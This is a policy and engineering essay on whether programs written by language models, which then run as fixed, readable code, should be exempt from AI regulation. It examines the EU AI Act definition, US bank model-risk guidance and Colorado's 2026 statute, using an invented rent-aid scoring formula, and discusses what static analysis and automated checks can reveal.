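# Whether exempting readable model-written code from AI rules is justified by its auditability

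## What the exemption would cover

A large language model is a computer system that produces text based on patterns in the large body of writing it was trained on. Much of that writing is code, so the model can also write programs. An organisation that has to make the same kind of decision thousands of times can therefore use a model in two ways. It can send every case to the model and use the answer, or it can have the model write a program once and then run that program on every case without the model.

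Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on systems that make consequential decisions about people. Some argue that a program written by an AI model deserves lighter treatment than the model itself, in the form of an exemption, because people can read, test and trace the program. Each of these laws has a scope rule, which sets out the systems its duties apply to. An exemption is any scope rule that excludes these programs, whether through an express exception or through the definition of AI.

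### How a model writes a program that runs without it

In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) asked a model which five species had caused the highest total damage cost across a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking wildlife. The model received only the question and a four-kilobyte description of the columns, which gave their names, types and ranges, with a few sample values. From these it wrote about a dozen lines of code that add up the costs for each species, sort the totals and keep the top five. The user's own machine ran the code over the full table, and Canada geese came first, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes. The user can store the program and run it on next year's file without calling a model again.

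Where a report gives no cost, the dozen-line program counts the cost as zero, although the user had not said what to do with blanks. Zero may be a sensible choice, but it lowers the ranking of any species whose reports often lack a figure, and only someone who reads the code will know that the program fills blanks this way.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to business decisions. The model runs only once, to write the program, which must pass checks on security, syntax, execution and accuracy before anyone uses it. On a benchmark of 400 structured tasks, the savings covered the one-time cost of writing the program after about 17 transactions. At a million transactions a month, the estimated total cost is $555, compared with $22,000 for calling the model each time. Organisations therefore have a strong financial reason to work this way regardless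 of the law.

A person can read the program but not the model because the two are made differently. People designed programming languages to be readable. A program has named inputs and explicit conditions and runs in a set order, so a reader can trace an output back to the lines that produced it. A language model instead consists of numerical parameters, often billions of them, which training sets by repeatedly adjusting each one to reduce the error on examples. A reader cannot tell from these numbers why the model gives an output, so the model is opaque.

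Neural networks are opaque because of how they are trained. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent write the parameters of small networks directly, without any training. On 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, the strongest agent's networks answered every held-out test correctly, often with fewer than 200 parameters. The network for finding a greatest common divisor uses Euclid's subtraction method. A fresh session of the agent could rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words. The agent did less well on language tasks, where it had no known algorithm to copy. Its networks for these tasks had around 190,000 parameters, and at spotting paraphrases they did worse than always giving the most common answer.

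Readable rules have a similar limit in office work. When Trooskens and colleagues used only fixed text patterns to extract key fields from messy invoices, they got 20.3% right, compared with 80.0% for a language model. Fixed rules suit tasks with tidy inputs, such as scoring a completed application form.

### The rent-aid program

Take an invented case. A city runs a fund for emergency rent aid and asks a language model for a program that ranks applicants. The model writes:

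```
score = 10 × months of arrears
      +  5 × dependants
      −  8 if the applicant has an employment gap over six months

grant aid if score is 35 or more
```

The city specified none of these numbers. The 10, the 5, the 8, the six months and the 35 all came from the model.

The exemption would cover model-written code, meaning programs whose text a language model produced, wholly or mostly. The code would also have to be fixed, meaning that it calls no learned model when it runs and gives the same output for the same input and stored state. Code can have one of these properties without the other. Programmers wrote fixed code for decades before language models existed, and a language model can write a program that calls a language model.

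### Readable, deterministic, free of learned parts, reviewed

People who talk about "auditable code" tend not to distinguish between these four properties. The rent-aid program is readable, deterministic and free of learned components, but finding out whether anyone has reviewed it requires information from the city, not just the program's text.

Determinism is a poor way to separate code from models, because a model can be made deterministic without becoming readable. Trooskens and colleagues found that their compiled programs gave identical results on every repeat, while a language model did so 95% of the time even with its randomness setting at zero. That variation comes largely from how companies serve models. Willison (2025), summarising work by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that providers process many users' requests in batches, whose sizes change with the load. LMSYS's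 *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adds that different batch sizes change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines replaced the routines responsible and ran an open model deterministically. A city that scored tenants with such a model would get the same answer for the same form every time and still not know why. A determinism test would also exclude a ten-line program that allots flats by lottery, which is readable but gives a different result on each run.

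Readable code can contain learned components. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) prints a rule for ordering jobs that adds up five features of the workload, with coefficients such as 1.20 and −1.84, and acts when the total exceeds zero. A reader can follow the sum and see whether each feature raises or lowers the total, but the coefficients came from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward. Poesia (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, combines features that a model writes as code with a decision tree that an algorithm learns from data. The result can be inspected and contains no neural network, but it is still learned. The scheduling rule looks much like the rent-aid formula, and a reader cannot tell from either text whether a weight came from a statute, from a fit to data or from a language model's first attempt.

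Readable rules can also rely on learned components. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), rules written with a language model's help choose which of several neural networks takes control. The rules show which network was chosen, but not why it acts as it does. Trooskens and colleagues print a program closer to public administration, which decides whether an insurer will cover a diabetes and weight-loss drug. It approves patients with type 2 diabetes and those with a body-mass index of 30 or more for whom an earlier treatment failed. Each decision traces to a line of code. But a language model supplies the diagnosis and the index by reading the patient's chart while the program runs, and the researchers concede that checks on the format of its answers cannot detect a plausible but wrong value. The program as a whole is therefore not fixed code, although its coverage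 rules alone would be.

Auditability is the degree to which an independent person can establish what a system does and whether that meets a stated requirement. A program can be auditable even if nobody has actually reviewed it. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. In it, a model wrote 174 short, readable programs to control a steel-rolling mill. An automated proof tool established that all 174 obey three safety rules, but the best performer still got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the slab had 3.400015 mm left to lose and the mill allowed 3.4 mm per pass, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a 0.5 mm pass, which the simulated mill ignored as too small. The program then repeated the request until time ran out. It also contains a branch, labelled as the conservative option, that can never run.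 Both faults are visible in the code. The researchers consider the programs open to expert inspection, but write that manual inspection does not scale because one search produces dozens of candidates.

None of their safety rules required the program to make progress, so no check on those rules could catch the stall. They lacked the right specification, a statement of what a program should do that someone can check it against. The rent-aid program has a worse problem. A reviewer can easily see that it deducts eight points for an employment gap, but the city never stated how many points it should deduct, so the reviewer can't tell whether eight is correct.

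### The duties at stake

The European Union's AI Act has the fullest list of duties, and it attaches them to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance gives as an example an AI system that ranks applicants for social housing by income, household size, employment status and similar facts. The rent-aid program does nearly the same job, so the duties would turn on whether it counts as an AI system at all. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's text as amended in July 2026. In plain words, and applied to the city, the duties come to this:

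| Duty | What the law requires | For the rent-aid program |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable harms to health, safety and rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life | Work out which tenants the formula could wrongly turn away |
| Data governance | Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | Test on applications that resemble the real ones |
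| Documentation | Set down before launch how the system meets the requirements | Explain the weights and the cut-off |
| Logging | Record events automatically | Keep a trail that links each refusal to its inputs |
| Information for users | State the purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks | Tell caseworkers what the score leaves out |
| Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Let a caseworker overturn a refusal |
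| Accuracy, robustness and security | Declare the measured accuracy; withstand errors and attacks | Find out what happens when a field is blank or false |

Providers must also monitor a system after launch and report serious incidents, as *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains. Where developers use no technique that involves training a model, the Act already limits its data rules to the test data. An exemption would therefore remove less from the data rules than from the duties in the other rows.

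These duties do not yet bind anyone who runs a benefits system. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them for stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. American lists of duties are shorter. OMB, the White House budget office, set seven minimum practices for federal agencies in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21: testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, an appeal process, and a way for the public to give feedback. Colorado repealed its broad AI statute in May 2026. Its replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), keeps transparency and documentation duties and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit delays it. How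 much an exemption would remove therefore depends heavily on where the city is.

### The argument for exemption

The case for leaving fixed code out of all this has a simple form:

1. Opacity is a main reason for AI rules.
2. Fixed code is not opaque.
3. Therefore those rules are unnecessary for fixed code.

The claim about opacity is well supported. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission explains the need for AI rules with the example that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone applying for a job or a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged. Engineers support the claim about fixed code. Pawlak and colleagues hold that when a model produces source code instead of a result, the code serves as the explanation, which an analyst can read, test and correct.

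The conclusion still goes further than the premises, because opacity is a main reason for the rules but not the only one. OMB's memorandum lists seven factors that create or worsen risk from AI, including inaccurate outputs, discriminatory outputs and use for tasks the system is poorly suited to. Opacity is not on the list, and a three-term formula can have all three of these problems. Several duties in the table would help a tenant even if the city printed the formula on every application form, because someone would still need to test it on realistic cases, keep records and have the power to overturn a bad result.

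So the premises support lifting only the duties that make up for opacity. Defenders of a full exemption must also claim that, because people can read the code, they will find the problems that the other duties would have caught. One objection is that the code shows a model's judgments, such as the eight-point penalty, but not whether a person examined them. Another is that models write so much code that reviewers may never read most of it. A third is that an exemption gives organisations a reason to move risky decisions into fixed code, where the duties would no longer apply but the harm could continue.

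## How current rules treat fixed code written by a model

Whether a city that runs the rent-aid program has AI duties depends mostly on how the law defines the systems it covers. Neither the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's definition nor Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions mentions programs that a language model wrote. American bank regulators do mention generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in guidance from April 2026, but the passage that sets the guidance's scope has no rule for the code such a model writes. None of these texts expressly exempts model-written code, so it avoids their rules only when it falls outside a definition.

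### The European definition

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements, most of which ordinary software can meet. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some independence from people, has explicit or implicit objectives, and produces outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after launch but need not. The rent-aid program plausibly meets all of these, since it turns a form into a grant or a refusal without anyone steering the calculation. The remaining element is inference, which means the system must infer from its input how to generate its outputs.

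Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains the definition, describes inference partly as a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". It names two families of techniques that make this possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The recital also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies or other legal entities.

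Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a system meets the Act's definition of AI depends largely on how developers build it. The guidelines divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element of the definition need not be present in both (paragraph 10). They tie the words "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase (paragraphs 28 to 31). For example, an algorithm can grow a decision tree from past cases, but the finished tree is a fixed list of if-then questions that learns nothing further. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026), a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, still classes such trees as capable of inference because data determined their questions. A program can therefore fall under the Act even if it has stopped learning or always gives the same answer to the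 same input.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) concludes that traditional rule-based systems written by humans fall outside the Act, even when they are complex and carry high risks. It compares two systems that decide the same asylum claims. The one that learned its method from data is AI, while the one that directly applies a set of human-defined rules is not.

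The EU AI Act's scope therefore does not depend on auditability. The Act covers a learned decision tree with five readable questions but not a vast hand-written program that nobody can follow. Some legal scholars object. Hermanns and colleagues cite Krönke, who argues that the Act should also cover complex rule-based systems because they can be just as hard to understand.

Even the boundary around human-written rules is unclear. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although doctors supplied their knowledge (paragraph 39). In the next paragraph, it repeats the exclusion for rules that people define. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, finds that the guidelines magnify contradictions already in recital 12. Hermanns and colleagues point out that almost any program could count as inferring from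 a symbolic representation of its task. They would therefore limit the definition to systems that work out *how* to decide, and exclude those that only work out a decision.

### Two readings of the rent-aid program

On one reading, the rent-aid program is ordinary software. The system to classify is the one the city runs, which adds three terms and compares the total with 35. Under paragraph 61 of the guidelines, classification should rest on a system's specific architecture and functionality. The program has no learned part. It also resembles the "classical heuristics" that paragraph 48 excludes, which apply predefined rules of thumb. The Commission's example is a chess program that evaluates positions with a formula and has not learned from data. On this view, the language model was only a tool the city used to write the program, much as programmers use a compiler to turn code into machine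 instructions.

The comparison with a compiler is weak, though. A compiler carries out choices the programmer has already made, but the city had not decided how many points to deduct for an employment gap.

On the other reading, the rent-aid program falls outside these exclusions because a model wrote its rules. Recital 12 excludes rules that natural persons *solely* defined, and no natural person at the city defined these. Paragraph 46 excludes basic data processing, whose rules it describes as human-programmed, but only where the system works "without any 'learning, reasoning or modelling' at any stage of the system lifecycle". The rent-aid program had a stage at which a machine-learning model derived an algorithm from an input, the city's request. Other summaries of the law support this reading. The law firm Orrick's note *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) describes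 inference as creating output without being bound solely by human-defined rules. The Austrian regulator RTR's *FAQ* describes the excluded software as based *exclusively* on rules that natural persons defined.

A defender of the city could reasonably argue that falling outside an exclusion does not make a program an AI system. Article 3(1) still requires the system itself to infer, and the language model that did the inferring is not part of the program. But a finished decision tree counts as an AI system even though the algorithm that grew it is not part of the tree. The defender could respond that the tree came from data about the task, whereas the language model had been given no rent-aid applications. Even this difference may not be enough, because Recital 12 refers to "inputs or data".

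The wider reading also raises the practical worry that a model's suggestion could turn even a bakery's stock list into an AI system. The consequences would be modest, however, because most AI systems carry no duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate, from when the Commission was preparing the proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The stock list would be among them, while the rent-aid program, as a high-risk use, would face the full set.

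It is unclear whether the Act treats fixed code written by a model as AI or as ordinary software. The wording of the exclusions suggests it is AI, but the requirement that the system itself must infer suggests it is ordinary software. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the question because they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act.

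### The levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven classify borderline cases more systematically, using five levels based on how strongly data influence the rule that turns inputs into outputs. The last column of the table below illustrates each level with an invented version of the rent-aid program.

| Level | What data determine | A rent-aid version |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | Nothing; human designers specify the whole rule in advance | Officials choose the factors, the points and the cut-off |
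| 1: parametric adaptation | The numbers within a fixed formula | Officials choose three factors, and a regression on past cases sets the points |
| 2: structural selection | Which of several prepared options to use | An algorithm picks the three most useful factors from a list of 20 |
| 3: structural construction | The structure of the rule itself | An algorithm builds a decision tree from past cases |
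| 4: representational construction | Also the features in which the system represents each case | A neural network learns from past applications what to look for |

Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that Level 0 is certainly not AI under the Act and that Levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer. The status of Levels 1 and 2 is unclear, largely because paragraph 42 of the guidelines is confusing. It excludes systems that improve or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", and can be read as excluding regression itself, the standard technique for fitting weights to data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties rejects that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that logistic regression remains covered when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public assistance. It also says it is bizarre that the Commission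 treats a method's long use as a sign that it is only basic data processing.

The rent-aid program fits this scale badly. It resembles Level 0 in that the rule is complete before the first application arrives and no applicant's data can change it. But at Level 0, human designers specify the whole rule in advance, and no human specified this one. The higher levels fit no better, because the program's points, factors and formula did not come from data about tenants.

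The language model, however, is itself a Level 4 system. Poretschkin and Naeven give a whole system the level of its highest-level data-processing component, so if the language model counts as a component, the three-term formula moves from Level 0 to Level 4. That would stretch the framework beyond its purpose, since they designed it for systems that learn from data about their task and did not consider code written by a language model. The difficulty is that Level 0 requires both that data did not shape the rule and that a person specified it. Both are true of conventional software, but in the rent-aid program no person specified the rule, even though no data about tenants shaped it.

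### Whether adopting a rule counts as defining it

If an official reads the formula, agrees with it and signs it off, the city could argue that a natural person has defined the rules after all. A bill drafted by staff is still the legislature's law once legislators pass it. Similarly, an official who understands a rule, has the power to change it and accepts responsibility for it has arguably made it the city's own.

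But the same argument would exempt systems that the Act plainly covers. A city could train a decision tree on ten years of refusals, have an official read and approve its five questions, and declare them human-defined. The word "defined" in Recital 12 also suggests more than approval, and "solely" leaves little room for rules written partly by a machine.

Poretschkin and Naeven's work on credit scoring bears on how much a person must contribute. They used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to build two scorecards, which award points for facts such as income and late payments. For the semi-automated card, an algorithm divided each fact into bands, and an automated procedure picked the facts to include. For the manual card, a person drew the bands after studying tables of default rates, then kept the facts that passed a set threshold. In both cards, the points are based on weights fitted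 by logistic regression. Poretschkin and Naeven place the semi-automated card at Level 3 and the manual card at Level 1.

The cards themselves are very similar. They reach 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a standard measure of how well scores separate people who default from those who do not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both divide borrowers into the same three bands by the number of payments they made 30 to 59 days late. The semi-automated card gives these bands 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual card 8, −14 and −29. Someone who saw only these rows could not tell which card an algorithm had structured. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that a classification must consider the entire workflow, because considering only the final regression would misclassify the semi-automated card.

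Human experts can change a system's level only by replacing what the algorithm produced. In the semi-automated card, two neighbouring income bands have the same points, and an expert would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven treat merging them as a minor adjustment that leaves the card at Level 3, since its structure still comes from the data. If the expert discards the algorithm's bands and sets new ones, the system loses the capability to infer. These classifications come from two researchers rather than a court, but they give a workable test.

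In the rent aid example, the test requires more than an official's signature. An official who changes the eight-point penalty to ten has adjusted the model's rule, while one who starts from the fund's purpose, decides how much each factor should count and writes a new formula has replaced it. The hardest case is an official who seriously considers other penalties and concludes that eight is right. That person has arguably defined the rule, yet the program is the same as if nobody had read it.

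Under the European definition, whether fixed code is exempt may depend on who chose its rules. The code does not contain that information, so a regulator would need records of how the city produced the program. This weakens supporters' argument that fixed code should be exempt because people can read it.

The city still has time before the answer matters in practice, because the Act's high-risk duties will not bind a benefits program until 2 December 2027. The Act's definition and outright bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

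### American banking guidance

American bank regulators define the scope of their guidance on models by the type of method. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with two other federal agencies. To control the risks of relying on models, it recommends that banks test a model before use, compare its outputs with what later happens, and have independent experts challenge its assumptions.

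"Model" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the debate. It means a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that can carry out tasks with some independence) because both are new and changing quickly.

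Together, these exclusions can leave out both a language model and the code it writes. For example, a bank might ask a language model for a program that decides when to refund overdraft fees, and the model might propose a refund for anyone who has held an account for two years and has had no refund in the past 12 months. The guidance excludes the language model because it is generative AI, and the program because it is a deterministic rule with no theory behind it. The guidance has no equivalent of the European phrase "solely by natural persons", so it doesn't matter that a machine chose the two-year requirement.

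This reading has limits because the exclusion for rule-based software depends on the program's use as well as its design. If the bank uses a model-written score to estimate which borrowers will default, it will struggle to argue that the score involves no statistical or financial theory, even if the language model guessed every weight. A fee-refund rule is much more likely to qualify for the exclusion than a credit score.

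Banks would have found the exclusion harder to claim under the previous guidance, from 2011. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the old definition also covered methods that apply mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions, and it expressly included approaches whose inputs rest on expert judgment. The agencies dropped that wording and added the word "complex". A points formula with guessed weights could have qualified as a set of assumptions under the old text. Under the new text, a bank has a better case for excluding a formula whose weights have no theory behind them, although such a formula seems to need checking more than most.

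A program that falls outside the guidance is still subject to some controls. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write in the footnote on generative AI that a bank's general risk management should guide its controls for any tool the document does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell likewise conclude that such tools remain subject to supervisors' general expectations. The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, so the position may change.

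SR 26-2 is also unenforceable, even for the models it covers, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. Excluding the refund program therefore exempts it, at most, from recommendations that mainly protect the bank, which is weak evidence that regulators consider fixed code harmless to the people it affects.

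### Colorado's scope by use

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's repealed AI statute, applies to technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The definition applies whether or not the technology infers or learns, and regardless of who or what wrote its rules. The law's main duties begin when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits.

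The rent-aid program fits this description whether a language model, a programmer or a committee wrote it. It would still fit if a caseworker made the final decision, because scoring and ranking applicants count as influencing an outcome.

The statute does have a long list of exclusions. Some remove a technology, others a kind of decision or a sector:

| Exclusion | What falls outside | Effect on the rent-aid program |
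|---|---|---|
| Everyday technology | Security software, firewalls, spam and robocall filters, networking, web hosting and related services, databases and storage, spell-checkers, calculators | Probably none, though the statute does not define "calculator" |
| Spreadsheets | Those that require human analysis and contain no machine learning, foundation model or language model | Possibly relevant if caseworkers keep the formula in a spreadsheet |
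| Clerical tools | Tools that a person uses only to prepare, translate, route or present information for human review | None, because the program produces a score |
| General-purpose chatbots | Those not intended for consequential decisions, if their terms of use prohibit using their content in one | None for the program; possibly relevant to the model that wrote it |
| Minor or routine decisions | Scheduling, customer-service triage, advertising, search, content moderation, routine school administration, and narrow data processing that does not influence the outcome | None, because the program affects who gets aid |
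| Security and financial crime | Cybersecurity, fraud prevention, identity checks, and controls on money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions, with limits on facial recognition | None for the ranking, but a separate fraud check could fall outside |
| Sectors with other rules | Insurers under a separate Colorado law on algorithms, many uses by health-care organisations under federal privacy law, and medical devices under the federal drug regulator | None |

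Whether the spreadsheet exclusion applies may also depend on who wrote the formula. Suppose the city puts the formula written by the language model into a spreadsheet, and caseworkers study the scores before deciding. The model plays no part when the spreadsheet runs. The exclusion applies only to spreadsheets that "do not use" such models, and the Colorado General Assembly did not specify whether past use counts. The present tense suggests that it does not. On that reading, moving model-written code into a spreadsheet could take it outside the statute's scope, as long as the spreadsheet really requires human analysis. The attorney general can adopt rules to clarify the statute and could close this gap.

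It is also uncertain whether the duties apply to the city itself, because they fall on a "person doing business in Colorado". That phrase plainly describes a company that runs the rent fund under contract but may not describe a city. A company that builds the program only for its own use avoids the duties of a developer, such as documenting the program's known limitations, but still has those of a deployer, the statute's term for whoever puts the system to use.

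A deployer must tell applicants that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain in plain language what role the program played. Applicants can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider the decision. But the statute does not require anyone to test the formula before launch. Under this law, a tenant who lost aid because of the eight-point penalty would have a right to learn that a program had scored the application, but neither the city nor its contractor would have to check whether the size of the penalty was sensible.

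## What inspection of fixed code can establish

The argument for an exemption depends on how much people can learn by examining a program, and they can learn a great deal about a small one. Anyone with the code of the rent-aid program can settle questions about it that nobody could settle about a large language model ranking the same tenants.

### From one refusal to every possible applicant

Suppose an applicant is four months behind on rent, has no dependants and has been out of work for a year. The program gives 40 points for the arrears and deducts eight for the employment gap, which leaves 32, three short of the cut-off. Without the deduction, the applicant would have received aid. The applicant can check this by hand and knows to dispute the deduction, for instance by showing that the gap lasted only five months.

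If the city has kept the application and the right version of the program, it can also rerun the decision years later and get 32 again. Trooskens and colleagues planned for this in their insurance program, which logs each decision with a version number for its rules.

Replay and version control support the exemption less than they seem to, because an opaque model can have both. Engineers can make a model deterministic and freeze it. Google compiled a learned model into Borg, the software that assigns work to the computers in its data centres. The model predicts how long virtual machines will run and, according to Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, goes through the same testing and release process as any other change to Borg. *LAVA* (2024), a paper on the system, reports that Google could update the model weekly but found it still accurate after a month.

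Readable code has a clearer advantage in static analysis, the examination of a program without running it. The simplest result is a list of the facts a program uses. The rent-aid program uses three, and an applicant's name and nationality are not among them, although it may still disadvantage a group in which employment gaps are common. Another technique, interval analysis, uses the ranges of a program's inputs to calculate bounds on its output. If arrears run from 0 to 24 months and dependants from 0 to 10, every score must lie between −8 and 290.

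Those limits allow only 550 combinations of inputs (25 × 11 × 2), and a computer can try them all in an instant. One surprising result is that a household with seven dependants and no arrears scores 35 and receives emergency rent aid.

Trying every case also shows what the employment penalty does. The points for arrears and dependants always add up to a multiple of five, so the eight-point penalty means that an applicant with an employment gap needs 45 of those points instead of 35. Any penalty from six to ten points would have the same effect, so raising it from eight to ten would not change any decisions. Removing it would change the outcome for nine of the 275 combinations of arrears and dependants.

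Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers concentrate on inputs at or near boundaries. If a program screens applicants by score, for example, they test scores just below, exactly at and just above the cut-off.

### Proving a property for all valid inputs

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone has tested. Suppose the city requires that an applicant who falls further behind on rent must never lose aid as a result if nothing else changes. Siboni and colleagues use a method that suits such requirements. They make two copies of a program, give both the same inputs except for one, and have an automated solver look for a case that breaks the requirement.

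Call the two applicants to the rent-aid program A and B. They have the same number of dependants, *d*, and the same employment status, *g*, which is 1 for a long gap in work and 0 otherwise. A has more months of arrears than B.

```
score A = 10 × (A's months) + 5d − 8g
score B = 10 × (B's months) + 5d − 8g

score A − score B = 10 × (A's months − B's months), which is above zero
```

The code would break the requirement only if B received aid with a score of at least 35 while A was refused with a score below 35. That is impossible because A's score is always higher than B's. The proof holds for any number of months, including numbers nobody has tested.

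The same method can find a fault. If the city asks whether the program ever gives aid to someone who owes no rent, the solver will return a case where it does, such as the household with seven dependants.

### What readability costs

These advantages would matter less if readable programs made much worse decisions than opaque models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they often do not, finding little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods when the data are structured and the columns have a clear meaning.

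The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm given data from one Florida county found three rules that predict about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Using fewer factors also reduces the chance of clerical error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-factor forms will contain a mistake.

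Rudin also objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. The simpler model cannot match the original in every case, since it could then replace the original. If it matches 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case out of ten. It may also rely on different facts from the original. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The rent-aid program avoids this problem because the same three lines make the decision and explain it.

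This is a strong argument for preferring readable systems, but Rudin does not use it to argue for exempting them. One of Rudin's proposals would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would make companies report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. An algorithm fitted the three arrest rules to records of what happened to real people, so anyone with those records can measure how often the rules are wrong. The city has no such evidence for its rent-aid formula.

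Google offers a case in which a company chose readable code for a large system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a tool in which language models propose programs and automated tests score them. It produced a rule that helps Borg choose a machine for each job:

```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg gives priority to machines with higher scores. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of both free resources. A job that would take 20% of each scores −2.4, while one that would take 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. This avoids leaving machines with spare memory but no spare processor capacity. A reader can also see that the formula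 would divide by zero, and so fail, on a job that requested no processor capacity.

By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could understand, debug and predict it. Google Cloud similarly describes the rules in a routing program that the tool wrote for the logistics company FM Logistic as clear and human-readable. These accounts come from Google, which offers the tool to businesses.

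Google's engineers, however, tested the scheduling rule rather than relying on reading it. They ran it in a simulator on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then measured its effect after release. Borg also applies the rule only to machines it has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine. The rent-aid program has no similar safeguard to prevent a bad score from causing a refusal.

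### Automated checks before use

Reading every program by hand is slow, so developers who use model-written code depend heavily on automated checks. To make checking easier, Trooskens and colleagues have the model write only functions of 20 to 50 lines, which go into pre-tested templates that handle routine work such as database access. The security stage then scans the program for known weaknesses, and the syntax stage checks that it is well-formed. The execution stage runs it in isolation on test cases, and the accuracy stage compares its outputs with known correct answers. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.

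On 400 function-calling tasks, in which a program must choose the right function and fill in its inputs from a written request, 384 programs passed. The other 16 were valid code, ran without errors, and failed only when the accuracy stage compared their outputs with the correct answers. Without an answer key, all 16 could have gone into use and produced wrong results. The city would have to create its own key by deciding in advance which sample applicants should receive aid.

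The scanner for unsafe code was less reliable. It caught 15 of 20 programs with planted vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. The full set of 135 security cases also tested a detector for hidden instructions that try to hijack a model, and that detector was right 96.7% of the time. A third check, for leaked prompts, caught only 12.5% of leaks in a simulation, which Trooskens and colleagues attribute to their test method.

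Fixed text patterns had done badly on the 5,680 invoices, and the approach no longer produced fixed code for them. The version that matched a language model's accuracy on key fields did so by calling a language model while it ran.

Both lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company in this business, and other developers had not yet adopted their evaluation methods at the time of publication. Their results are good evidence that checks can catch many faulty programs, but weaker evidence of how often checks would miss faults elsewhere.

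Their own example of an insurance program shows what a careful reader can catch. The specification says to check that a patient's body-mass index is between 10 and 100. The printed program, which may be abridged, instead checks a blood-sugar measurement that plays no part in its decision. A body-mass index wrongly recorded as 300 would pass and could help a patient qualify for the drug. Anyone can find this mismatch, but only by comparing the program with the specification.

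### An audit tool with faults of its own

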